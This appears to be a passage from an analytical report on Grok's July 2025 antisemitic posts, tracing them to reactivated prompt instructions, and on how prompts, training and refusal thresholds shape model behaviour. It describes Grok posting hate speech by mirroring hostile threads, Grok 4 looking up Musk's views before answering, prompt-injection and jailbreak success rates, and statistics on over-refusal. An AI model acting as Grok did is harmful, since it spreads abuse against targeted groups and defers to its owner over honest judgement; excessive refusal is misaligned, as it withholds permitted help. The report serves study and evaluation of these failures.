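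xAI noticed the problem on the morning of July 8 and switched off the bot's text replies at 3:13 pm Pacific, a little over 16 hours after the update. About an hour later, the Grok account announced that xAI was removing "inappropriate posts" and had taken steps to block hate speech before the bot posted it. That night, xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt, and for a time the bot answered only with images, as The Decoder reported. Burke (2025), in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, reported the next day that the deletions had followed complaints about the posts. The Anti-Defamation League was among those who complained.

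### The mechanism in xAI's account

xAI gave its explanation late in the night of July 11 to 12, along with an apology for what it called "horrific behavior". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes most of the technical part.

When a user tags Grok, the model receives xAI's instructions together with the posts in the thread. The July 7 update changed code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the model starts to write. According to xAI, the update unintentionally added instructions that the company had stopped using to the model's input. They told Grok that it was "maximally based", internet slang for holding opinions without caring who disapproves, and to distrust mainstream authority and media and mention any news related to the post.

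xAI's engineers then ran ablations, which are experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. They traced the behavior to three instructions:

- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post already said.

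The second and third instructions could be harmless in a friendly thread, where they would produce a friendly reply. But if a user tagged Grok under a series of posts blaming Jews for a disaster, the old instructions would require it to match the tone of those posts, be engaging and not worry about giving offense. Another antisemitic post would best satisfy all three. xAI said that Grok prioritized following the earlier posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

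xAI added that the instructions made Grok reinforce any leaning that users had already triggered, including hate speech in the same thread. Since Grok's replies appear in the thread too, one hateful reply becomes part of what the bot reads before the next one. 80,000 Hours suggests that search may have created a second loop of this kind. Grok can look up current posts on X, and by that afternoon many of them were about Grok praising Hitler. This is a guess, because xAI has not explained how the bot used search that day.

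Such loops were a known danger. In 2016, Microsoft took its Twitter chatbot Tay offline within a day because users had baited it into making racist and antisemitic statements. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) compares Grok to Tay and quotes an expert who considers chatbots with live internet access riskier for this reason.

The mechanism fits much of what happened. A user supplied the name MechaHitler, users also supplied the scenarios for the sexual fantasies, and one of the obscene replies in Polish began by agreeing with the person who had tagged the bot. The mechanism fits the first "Steinberg" exchange less well. In 80,000 Hours' version, the account's post attacked white children but didn't mention Jews, and Grok added the remark about the surname. Engadget also reports that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references.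 The historian Angus Johnston objected to the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok, according to an article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Invisible text or other posts in the thread could account for some of these cases, but where they don't, Grok did more than copy the tone around it.

xAI's statement gives no figures from the ablations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often Grok produced hateful replies with all three instructions in place, or how much of the behavior disappeared when the engineers removed each one.

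The statement also describes how xAI tests @grok. The company first evaluates a new language model by itself for "raw intelligence and general hygiene". It then connects the model to the bot and tests the whole system, including the bot's special prompt, against the range of personas that users adopt on X. This stage includes red-teaming. The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025) quotes the company as saying it evaluates the bot "for performance and behavior" before releases.

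xAI says these tests begin when a new model arrives. The July 7 update changed the code but not the model, and the statement does not make clear whether anyone tested it before release. A short test of the full system with hostile threads would probably have exposed the fault, since users found it within hours. After the incident, xAI ran such a test by simulating the threads that had set off the bad replies. It also deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system, and said that it had added monitoring and pre-release checks. xAI had promised a monitoring team in May, but many hours still passed between the update and the shutdown.

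### Competing explanations

On July 9, before xAI gave its explanation, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, which left it open to manipulation. His account agrees with xAI's later statement that the bot followed the thread too closely, but it emphasizes users' behavior and leaves out xAI's own instructions to follow the thread.

Outside observers at first blamed the system prompt lines that xAI had published on July 6. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches the public about AI's capabilities and dangers, told Fortune (2025) on July 8 that Grok's apparent shift to the right had followed the change in its system prompt. Two days later, the independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Grok 4* that the lines about media bias and politically incorrect claims were the most likely cause of the antisemitic posts.

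Both relied on the only instructions they could see. After xAI's statement, Willison added a correction saying that the company was blaming different instructions, which it had never published. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he reports that the line about offending politically correct people appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts.

Some of the reactivated text resembled a prompt that outsiders knew. Hansen told Fortune that an update two months earlier had included a warning to Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, and the reactivated text contained a similar warning. The line about giving offense was new by comparison, and it was one of the three lines that xAI blamed.

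Willison's finding shows a weakness in the safeguard xAI announced in May, when it said the public would be able to review every prompt change. Employees copied prompts to GitHub by hand, and on July 8 the published file showed the prompt xAI intended the bot to use, not the one it was receiving. Willison recommended that the public collection update automatically whenever xAI puts a new prompt into use. That would help only if the copy included everything the model receives, because the July 7 instructions came through code rather than an edit to the published prompt.

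Writing before xAI's explanation, Mowshowitz considered the published line too mild to have caused the posts and discussed three other possibilities. The first was that a change in the sources Grok's search returned had changed its answers without any new instruction. Grok had cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to support some partisan answers that week. The second was a larger change to the prompt two days earlier. According to an observer Mowshowitz quotes, xAI had removed lines that told Grok to be careful with posts on X and with search results. The third was further training, which Mowshowitz assumed by default unless something else explained the posts.

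xAI's discovery of the old instructions makes the training explanation less necessary, but the missing caution about X posts may still have contributed. Grok would then have had an order to match the tone of a thread and less reason to doubt what the thread contained. xAI's later fix points the same way. The revised prompt told Grok to assume bias in the views of X users as well as the media, while the July 6 version had named only the media.

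xAI's account also covers only the 16 hours after the update. It does not explain the replies about Jewish executives in Hollywood, which Grok had posted at least a day earlier. Those replies were milder and attributed their claims to critics, so they may have had another cause, such as a prompt change that xAI had not published, different search results or additional training. Musk's announcement of July 4 is compatible with any of these.

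### Which model wrote the posts

The model was Grok 3, which xAI had released in February 2025 and replaced with Grok 4 on the night of July 9, the day after the shutdown. The posts are easy to mistake for a fault in Grok 4, both because of the timing and because Grok, shortly before the shutdown, described its earlier posts as an error "from an earlier model iteration". That description is not evidence of a new model, because language models cannot reliably report which version they are or what their developer has changed.

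If xAI's account is right, Grok 3's weights did not change between Monday afternoon and Tuesday morning, and only the system around them got worse. This was therefore not a regression in the strict sense, because no newer model was involved.

The best outside support for this account is that Grok's private tab on X seemed unaffected. Mowshowitz wrote on July 9 that, in all reports so far, only the public bot had gone wrong. xAI likewise said that no other service based on its models was affected. A fault in shared weights would probably have shown up in both places. The sudden start on Tuesday also fits a change in the software better than one in training.

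The public bot could still have run a separately trained version of Grok 3, and outsiders had no access to its weights. In tests in April, Grok no longer criticized Musk and Trump for spreading misinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder took this as a sign that xAI might be using other controls, such as additional training. On July 8, the Grok account wrote that user feedback allowed xAI to "update the model where training could be improved". On balance, the evidence suggests that the model did not change on July 7 and 8, but there is much less evidence about what xAI did over the preceding weekend.

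The July 6 prompt line was deliberate, but xAI says the July 7 update was a mistake. The update contributed more to the worst posts, though someone at xAI had originally written the old instructions for Grok. Mowshowitz and Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, both doubted that a prompt change could have had the same effect on competing models.

### The aftermath in Grok 4

Musk introduced Grok 4 as "maximally truth-seeking", and xAI released it without a system card. Within days, users found two new problems, one of which resulted directly from the July 8 posts.

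That problem affected Grok 4 Heavy, a version that works longer on each answer and was available only to subscribers paying $300 a month. When users asked for its surname, it answered "Hitler", The Verge reported in *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*. xAI explained on July 15 that the model had no surname, searched the internet for one and found the MechaHitler meme. The posts had appeared in search results and changed the answers of a different model, which had never received the instructions behind the original fault.

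The other problem was that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions. When Willison asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before replying. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment. A question about the best type of mango did not trigger a search. Grok 4 gave a longer answer with a range of sources when the user asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support.

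Grok 4's prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. Willison suggested that the model used Musk's views to guide its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI's statement of July 15 gave nearly the same explanation, saying that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked for what the company or Musk had said so that it could align with them. Two days earlier, xAI had written that "a fix to the underlying model" was on the way. Willison told the Associated Press that software buyers do not want surprises like these, in a report he quotes in *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* (2025).

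Meanwhile, xAI added instructions to Grok's prompt on July 15 (Willison, 2025). It told Grok to base its answers on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also told Grok not to trust third-party sources on the web and X about its own identity, and to avoid searching there when a user asked who it was. xAI soon extended the instruction against searching to cases where the user explicitly requested a search.

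The "politically incorrect" line survived in more than one product:

| Date in July 2025 | Prompt | The "politically incorrect" line |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Grok 3 | Added |
| 8, at night | Grok 3 | Removed |
| 11 | Grok 4 | Present |
| After the apology of 11–12 | Revised prompt for the bot on X | Present, with a stricter standard of evidence |
| After the changes of 15 | Grok 4 | Present, though one report suggested its removal |

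The stricter version required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. It also allowed Grok to ignore a user who tried to force a partisan answer to a political question.

Reports conflict on whether xAI's final change removed Grok's permission to be politically incorrect. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* states that xAI "seems" to have removed it. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found the permission in the published Grok 4 prompt, alongside the new instruction about independent analysis. The Verge also reported on July 15 that xAI had briefly removed the line and then restored it. MediaPost's account is more reliable than BusinessGhana's because it reproduces the wording. Both could be accurate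 if the two outlets looked at different files, since xAI kept Grok 4's instructions in more than one.

xAI blamed the older instructions, not this line, so keeping the line is consistent with its explanation. The decision also shows that xAI still wanted Grok to make politically incorrect claims, but with better evidence and less deference to the users who tagged it.

### Official responses

Turkey acted first, when a court blocked some of Grok's content after the authorities said the chatbot had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdogan, the country's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Reuters described a block on particular content, though some reports called it a ban on the chatbot. *Grok's Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025) also reports a criminal investigation in Turkey.

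Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to investigate possible violations of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (heise online, *Anti-Semitic attacks by X-KI Grok*). On July 10, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Commission was in touch with X (Euronews, *EU Commission talking to X about Grok's antisemitic comments*, 2025). Members of the US Congress sent a letter of inquiry about the antisemitic posts.

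Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X on July 9 without giving a reason. Some of the sexual posts the day before had targeted her, but there is no direct evidence that they led to her departure.

On January 26, 2026, the European Commission announced a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, Bellissens (2026) connects the investigation with Grok's widespread use to produce nude images of women and children, rather than with Poland's earlier request.

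## What a change of instructions can do to the same model

xAI attributed Grok's July 2025 posts to a change in its instructions, but it has not published the tests behind that claim. Better evidence comes from other changes that xAI made to Grok's prompts, some to loosen the model and some to restrain it.

### How a prompt acts on fixed weights

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it runs a calculation on all the text so far and produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Let s be the system prompt, x the conversation, y the reply and θ the weights. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

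p(y | s, x; θ) = p(y₁ | s, x; θ) × p(y₂ | s, x, y₁; θ) × p(y₃ | s, x, y₁, y₂; θ) × …

Editing the prompt changes part of the text that the calculation works on (s), but not the numbers that training changes in the calculation (θ).

A small edit to the system prompt can have a large effect because each token the model writes depends on the ones before it. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of opening its reply to a hostile thread with an insult, and a new instruction raises this to 30%. A reply that opens with an insult usually stays hostile, so changing the odds of the first few words affects the whole message. Post-training strengthens the effect by teaching the model to follow the system prompt as instructions rather than read it as ordinary text. Since the same prompt precedes every conversation, an edit reaches all users at once.

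### Separating the prompt from the training

To isolate the prompt's effect, a tester changes s and keeps θ fixed, using the same conversations and the same judge. To isolate the effect of training, the tester changes θ and keeps s fixed. Doing both produces four failure rates. Anthropic's September 2026 tests, which it ran with its filters off, come close to a complete example. These are the shares of harmful requests with which two of its models gave some help:

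| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Effect of the different weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 3.66% | 5.33% | +1.67 points |
| claude.ai prompt | 1.46% | 0.47% | −0.99 points |
| Effect of the prompt | −2.20 points | −4.86 points | Interaction: −2.66 points |

The interaction is the difference between the prompt's effects on the two models. If R(s, θ) is the failure rate, with 0 for the old prompt or model and 1 for the new one, then

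interaction = [R(s₁, θ₁) − R(s₀, θ₁)] − [R(s₁, θ₀) − R(s₀, θ₀)].

An interaction of zero would mean the prompt changes both models' failure rates by the same number of points. Here the prompt helped Fable 5.1 more than twice as much as Opus 5, enough to reverse their order. The calculation assumes that claude.ai gives both models the same prompt, which may not be exactly true. The "weights" column includes every difference between the models, such as their size and pretraining data, not just their safety training.

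When a developer releases new weights and a new prompt together, users see only two of the four combinations of model and prompt, the old model with the old prompt and the new model with the new prompt. The effects of the two changes may partly cancel out.

### A looser prompt for Grok 4 Fast

The clearest public example of a prompt making a model more permissive is Grok 4 Fast, a faster and cheaper variant of Grok 4 that xAI released in September 2025. SpeechMap, a volunteer project that tracks how models handle requests for controversial speech, scored it at 78%, whereas xAI's models usually scored above 90%. Someone at xAI then asked the project to retest the model because the company had changed the system prompt it adds to conversations to make the model refuse less often.

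| Grok 4 Fast | Compliance before | Compliance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 77.5% | 94.1% | +16.6 points |
| Without reasoning | 77.9% | 97.9% | +20.0 points |

The new prompt reduced the model's failures to comply by about 75% when the model reasoned before answering, and by about 90% when it did not.

The model's weights probably did not change, but nobody outside xAI has confirmed this. SpeechMap reports only that xAI changed the prompt, and outsiders cannot inspect a model that runs on xAI's servers. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) confirms that the company placed a safety prompt before every conversation, ahead of any system prompt from outside developers. Editing the safety prompt was therefore an easy way to change the model's behavior everywhere, and xAI had little reason to retrain the model for the same purpose. However, it could have adjusted its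 input filters at the same time. Only xAI can settle this, by running the old prompt again on the same model.

SpeechMap's requests were for contentious speech, such as satire, protest and criticism of governments, not for help with crimes. The safety prompt instructed the model not to help users who clearly intended to commit crimes such as hacking, terrorism or child sexual exploitation. Many of the refusals that xAI removed were therefore probably over-refusals, a side effect of a prompt about crime.

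It is unclear whether the edit also made Grok 4 Fast more helpful to criminals. xAI's card lists the share of harmful requests that the model answered as 0.00, but xAI measured this before release, with the original prompt, so the edit may have made the score out of date. SpeechMap's retest does not cover such requests.

The card also reports a better-controlled test of a prompt, though it measures honesty rather than toxicity. MASK's 1,000 questions pressure a model to contradict what it otherwise treats as true. When Grok 4 Fast reasoned first, it did so on 47% of the questions, and on 21% after xAI added a short instruction to answer truthfully and not mislead the user. Without reasoning, the same instruction reduced the rate only from 63% to 54%. An instruction's effect can therefore depend heavily on whether the model reasons first, but reasoning does not always strengthen it. In SpeechMap's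 retest, the new prompt made slightly more difference without reasoning.

### A stricter prompt, and xAI's scores since

xAI had already used a prompt to make Grok 4 refuse more. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated six weeks after the model's release, the company acknowledged that earlier versions of Grok had been willing to help with serious crimes. It therefore put a refusal policy in Grok 4's system prompt. The policy told the model to decline requests that showed a clear intent to cause severe, imminent harm, and xAI added a warning about jailbreaks. According to xAI, the policy "greatly reduces" the rate at which Grok 4 answers harmful requests, because the model reasons about the policy before it replies.

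xAI published the scores only with these measures in place. Grok 4 answered 0% of harmful requests, rising to at most 1% with a jailbreak. On AgentHarm, a public test that asks agents to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud and harassment, it went along with 14%. A model that had answered 90% of harmful requests without the policy, and one that had answered 5%, could both end up with the same 0%. The size of the prompt's effect therefore cannot be read from the card. xAI also used filters that blocked requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material, and it did not state whether they were on during the tests.

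xAI gradually moved its refusal policy from the prompt into the weights. It trained Grok 4 Fast on examples of correct refusals but kept the safety prompt as a reminder. For Grok 4.1, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes training on good responses to both harmful and harmless requests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a further step, in which the company trained the model on examples of reasoning about the policy and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to refine the line between what it refuses and what it answers.

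These are the scores the company has published since August 2025. Where there are two, the first is for the model with reasoning and the second without:

| Model | Date of card | Harmful requests answered | AgentHarm | Conditions of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 0% | 14% | Refusal policy in the prompt, requests in English only |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 0% / 0% | 8% / 10% | Refusal training and safety prompt, requests in English only |
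| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 7% / 5% | 14% / 4% | Production prompt, requests in six languages |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 0% | 30% | Requests in six languages, system prompt not specified |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 0.93% | No score | Requests described differently, several layers of safeguards |

The jump from 0% to 7% with Grok 4.1 isn't good evidence of a regression. While testing that model, xAI discovered that its earlier results covered only the English requests, although its model cards had described a test in six languages. The company warned that the new results were not directly comparable with the old ones. Grok 4.1 may have been worse at refusing in other languages than in English, and the same may have been true of Grok 4.

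Grok 4.1 answered 7% of plain requests and only 2% of those with a jailbreak, but the two figures probably don't measure the same thing. xAI describes the jailbreak test as measuring whether an attack makes the model answer something it would otherwise have refused, so the test may leave out requests that Grok 4.1 answered without a jailbreak.

Grok 4.20's rate of answering harmful requests in chat fell to almost zero, but its AgentHarm score rose to 30%, about twice that of Grok 4 or Grok 4.1 with reasoning. Prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads, succeeded 33% of the time, up from 5% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning. xAI still wrote that the model "refuses most requests" on AgentHarm, the same phrase it used in the previous card.

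The prompt may account for some of this increase. xAI tested Grok 4 with the refusal policy in its prompt and Grok 4.1 with the prompt its customers got, but it does not say which prompt it used for Grok 4.20. If xAI had removed the policy from the prompt by then, the comparison reflects changes in both the prompt and the weights. Other evidence suggests that the weights contributed. In Li and colleagues' paired test, Grok 4.20 also broke rules more often than Grok 4.1, although that test included no malicious requests.

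xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with 0.93% of harmful requests, compared with 1.10% for Grok 4.5. This is not a continuation of the older series. xAI describes the new requests as ranging from overt to well hidden, and it credits refusals to a combination of training, system prompts and, in some products, filters. Earlier cards also rounded to whole percentages, so the difference between Grok 4.20's 0% and Grok 4.6's 0.93% could be smaller than it looks. The new card has no AgentHarm score, which leaves open whether the 30% has come down.

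xAI's jailbreak tests had mixed results even between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. Compliance with the company's standard set of jailbreaks fell from 0.73% to 0.04%, but on StrongREJECT, a public test, it rose from 1.5% to 3.9%.

### How far prompts moved Grok's politics

In 2025, reporters at The New York Times tested how Grok's answers changed with its system prompt. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, they sent Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, through its API. They repeated the questions with different system prompts that xAI had used over time. If the API ran the same model throughout, only the system prompt changed.

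Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of neutral statistics. Under the July 6 prompt, it named the left. By July 11, xAI's changes had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok's answer on the number of genders also changed from "potentially infinite" on July 8 to two on July 11.

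The prompts had much less effect on Grok's answers about abortion and discrimination, which still leaned left. The Times saw this as a limit on what Musk could achieve through system prompts. Roon, a pseudonymous AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, had similarly argued in July that a prompt can make a model answer in a particular way but cannot easily remove its deeper habits, such as its worldview and taboos, and that trying to do so leaves it full of contradictions. That would fit Grok's behavior on July 8, when it praised Hitler in one reply and condemned him in another.

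The reporters also put the questions to "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public bot's political slant came from deliberate editorial choices. The test supports this for the questions that the prompts affected, since the slant largely disappeared without xAI's instructions.

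But the test measured political leaning, not toxicity. A model can give the same survey answers as its competitors and still be easier to push into racist abuse. The Times worked from prompts that xAI had used at various points, but xAI's public collection never included the instructions it blamed for the antisemitic posts. The survey questions also didn't resemble the hostile threads in which Grok wrote the worst of those posts.

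More explicit instructions can have a more obvious effect. Informed Comment (2025) describes researchers who imitated the May 2025 incident in which Grok kept bringing up South Africa. They prefaced ordinary prompts with text telling the model to treat claims of "white genocide" as true and to cite a particular chant. xAI had not published its altered prompt, so the researchers had to guess the wording. Their experiment therefore shows that such an instruction could produce the behavior, but not that xAI used that instruction.

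### Would the same prompt have worked on another model?

The software developer Ian Bicking objected that a small change to the prompt could not push other companies' models into writing what Grok wrote in July. If he is right, xAI's training must be partly responsible. In the two-by-two comparison, this would be an interaction, meaning that the same instructions have a large effect with Grok's weights and little or none with those of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. His claim is compatible with xAI's statement that the model had not changed, because a faulty prompt can set off bad behavior that only some models are prone to.

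Other observers had similar doubts. Mowshowitz was "very confident" that adding the published line about politically incorrect claims to a competitor's prompt would not have caused anything similar. Goedecke thought a prompt was the likely cause of the "white genocide" replies, but that the Nazi material was too extreme for a prompt alone to have caused. He suspected the stage of training that uses human ratings. Read Max's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* argues that editing a prompt is generally not enough to change a chatbot's whole personality, and that new training data probably contributed.

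These judgments come from experience rather than experiments, and they do not address the instructions that xAI later blamed. The published line asked for claims that Grok could substantiate. In an antisemitic thread, the blamed lines pushed much harder toward abuse, so a correct judgment about the published line might not apply to them.

No published experiment has given Grok's July instructions to other companies' models, partly because xAI never released the complete text. Similarly, *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) could not analyze an earlier Grok 3 incident because the altered prompt was not public. The paper did show that ideological prompts affect several companies' models. Kröger and Barkett wrote pairs of system prompts, one neutral and one that gave the model a religious outlook or a belief in a conspiracy theory, and asked the model the same general questions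 under both.

Kröger and Barkett then converted the replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compared the average for each prompt. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the replies between the two groups and recalculated the difference. The method detected 73 of 77 religious changes in GPT-4o and 76 of 77 in Claude Sonnet 4. For the conspiracy theories, it detected all 62 changes in GPT-4o and 61 of 62 in Claude. It also detected the change in all 37 comparisons in which they had added a conservative Christian outlook to Grok 4's real prompt, and it gave no false alarms in 13 comparisons without a change.

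This shows that such instructions do affect competing models. But the method detects any systematic difference in the replies, and even a typing error in a prompt can cause one. It does not show how much the models' replies changed or whether the models would have written anything hateful.

The strongest evidence against a sweeping version of Bicking's claim comes from the 2023 *DecodingTrust* tests, in which a hostile system prompt made GPT-4 produce toxic output again. But that prompt was much more explicit than the July lines, and developers have improved their training since, so the result doesn't show that those lines would have worked on GPT-4o or Claude in 2025.

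Outsiders could run a partial test now, because Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines that xAI blamed. A tester would give several models the same hostile threads, with and without those lines in their system prompts, and collect many replies to each thread. Raters would judge how toxic the replies were without knowing which model wrote them. If the lines made Grok 3 much more toxic and the other models only slightly more so, the result would support Bicking's view. Even then, the lines might have a different effect in the complete prompt, which contained other outdated instructions.

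There are some signs that xAI's training differed from its competitors'. CBS News cites a Business Insider investigation that found xAI's guidelines told the people who help train Grok to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". But the same guidelines said that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirmed or denied a user's bias. The guidelines are not evidence that xAI trained Grok to tolerate racism, and the unprompted version's neutral answers suggest that training had not made Grok 3's ordinary politics very different.

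xAI's own tests of later models offer more direct evidence that training affects how much damage a bad prompt can do. For the Grok 4.20 card, xAI used an automated auditor, an AI tool that builds scenarios to pressure the model into misbehaving. It reported how often three versions of Grok cooperated with misuse, including under system prompts that encouraged it:

| Audit | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
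|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Agent tasks | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| System prompt encouraging misuse | 16% | 20% | 32% |

The hostile prompts raised Grok 4.20's rate by 14 points over the ordinary agent tasks but did not change Grok 4's. Bicking's objection depends on instructions affecting models differently, as they did here, but these results concern misuse rather than antisemitism, and all three models come from xAI. The auditor also builds its scenarios as it goes, so the models did not face identical tests, and xAI does not report the number of scenarios or a margin of error.

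xAI attributes the increase to Grok 4.20 following system prompts better, which exposes a gap in Bicking's reasoning. If Grok obeyed instructions that a competing model would have resisted, xAI may have trained it too little to refuse hateful content. But it may also have trained it very well to do what the system prompt says. Developers want that second quality, because it is what makes a refusal policy in the prompt effective, and it gives a careless or hostile prompt more power as well.

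## Decisions to refuse fewer requests

In 2025, several developers announced that they wanted their models to refuse fewer requests. A refusal rate can fall because the developer loosened the policy or because the model became more accurate, and simple arithmetic can distinguish the two causes.

### Refusal as a threshold

Suppose a chatbot gives each request a score for how harmful it looks and refuses every request that scores above a threshold, t. Acceptable requests score 0 on average, and harmful ones score d. Both kinds vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A larger d means that the chatbot tells the two kinds apart more accurately, while t reflects the developer's policy. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, then

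share of acceptable requests refused = 1 − Φ(t)

share of harmful requests answered = Φ(t − d)

| Accuracy (d) | Threshold (t) | Acceptable requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 7% | 31% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 31% |

With d = 2, raising the threshold from 1 to 1.5 cuts over-refusal by more than half but nearly doubles harmful compliance, to 31%. If the chatbot then improves to d = 3 and the threshold stays at 1.5, over-refusal remains at 7% and harmful compliance falls to 7%. If the developer instead uses the improvement to loosen the policy and raises the threshold to 2.5, the chatbot refuses almost no acceptable requests but again answers 31% of harmful ones. That is nearly twice the original chatbot's rate, even though the improved chatbot is better at recognizing harm, and the increase is due entirely to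 the higher threshold.

Choosing a threshold also means deciding how bad each kind of error is. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful. With d = 2, moving t from 1 to 1.5 gets about 909 more acceptable requests answered, along with 15 more harmful ones. The threshold with the lowest total cost is

t = d/2 + (1/d) × ln(99 × cost of a wrong refusal / cost of a harmful answer)

A threshold of 1 is therefore right if a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and a threshold of 1.5 is right if it is about 36 times as bad. A developer might find a ratio of 36 far too high for an insulting poem and far too low for help with a weapon, which is a reason to set different thresholds for different subjects.

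These numbers are made up for illustration, and a real model might not reduce a request to one score. The arithmetic also assumes that everyone agrees which requests are harmful. If a developer reclassifies a type of request as harmful or harmless, both error rates change even if the chatbot behaves exactly as before.

### What developers announced

In February 2025, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to "intellectual freedom", meaning that its models may discuss any idea unless doing so would seriously harm someone. They should answer politically and culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully and without promoting an agenda, but they should still never give detailed instructions for building a bomb.

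Meta reported that Llama 4 refused less than 2% of the time on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that advocates freedom of expression, quotes this figure in *AI Models Chapter* (2025), its review of eight companies' policies. The review also quotes Google, which wanted Gemini 2.5 to refuse fewer harmless requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than its predecessor on some of Google's own safety tests. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4 more often answered ambiguous requests with general information, where the previous Sonnet would have refused outright.

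xAI went further than the others. According to The Future of Free Speech, it was the only one of the eight companies whose terms contained no rule against hate speech or disinformation. The terms instead warned users that Grok might respond with coarse language, crude humor, sexual situations or violence, depending on the features they chose and how they wrote. xAI's acceptable use policy also describes an aim to "maximize" users' control. None of this committed xAI to helping criminals, and by August 2025 it had given Grok 4 a written policy on refusing serious crimes.

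A model can be permissive even when its developer's policy is not, as with the French company Mistral. Mistral's rules prohibit content that promotes hate or discrimination, and they define the protected groups more precisely than any other company's in the review. The Future of Free Speech gave Mistral zero out of six points for its stated commitment to free expression, yet Mistral Medium 3.1 accepted 95% of the think tank's controversial requests. Outsiders cannot tell whether Mistral intended this or simply did less to train the model to refuse, because it publishes almost nothing about its training.

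### Tests of contested speech

SpeechMap, the volunteer project whose results led xAI to loosen Grok 4 Fast's prompt, measures this kind of permissiveness. A developer who goes by xlr8harder launched it in April 2025. It asks models to write speeches, essays and other texts on nearly 500 themes, and another language model judges whether each reply completes the task, evades it or refuses it. A model's score is the share of tasks it completes. AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All* reports that Grok 3 scored 96.2% at launch, against an average of 71.3% across 34 models.

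By contrast, when SpeechMap tested 18 OpenAI models released over two years, the newer ones tended to complete fewer requests. GPT-4.1 completed slightly more than its immediate predecessor but fewer than earlier models. It was released two months after OpenAI committed to intellectual freedom, perhaps too soon for the new policy to have affected its training. But in a later ranking of 19 developers by their recent models, SpeechMap still placed OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th.

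xAI held first place in that ranking, although Mistral 3 Large had just set the record for a single model at 98.1%, a tenth of a point above Grok 4. Mistral later took first place among developers because of an odd result for Grok 4.20. With reasoning, the model scored 98.2%, but without it only 62.6%. SpeechMap suggests two explanations. Training a model to reason can change other behavior that nobody is monitoring, or xAI may have adjusted the model's willingness to answer only in the reasoning mode. In either case, xAI probably did not intend a 36-point gap.

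Small differences in these scores mean little, because the scores depend on which model judges the replies. SpeechMap first used GPT-4o, then switched to xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly to save money. When the new judge reassessed 569,000 old replies, about 5% of the labels changed. The overall completion rate barely moved, but some models' scores changed considerably. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 27.1% to 20.8%, and the largest version of Gemma 3 fell from 82.5% to 74.6%. These shifts are all much smaller than the gap between Grok 4.20's two modes. The switch also creates a possible conflict of interest, because an xAI model now judges xAI's competitors, though SpeechMap publishes all its data.

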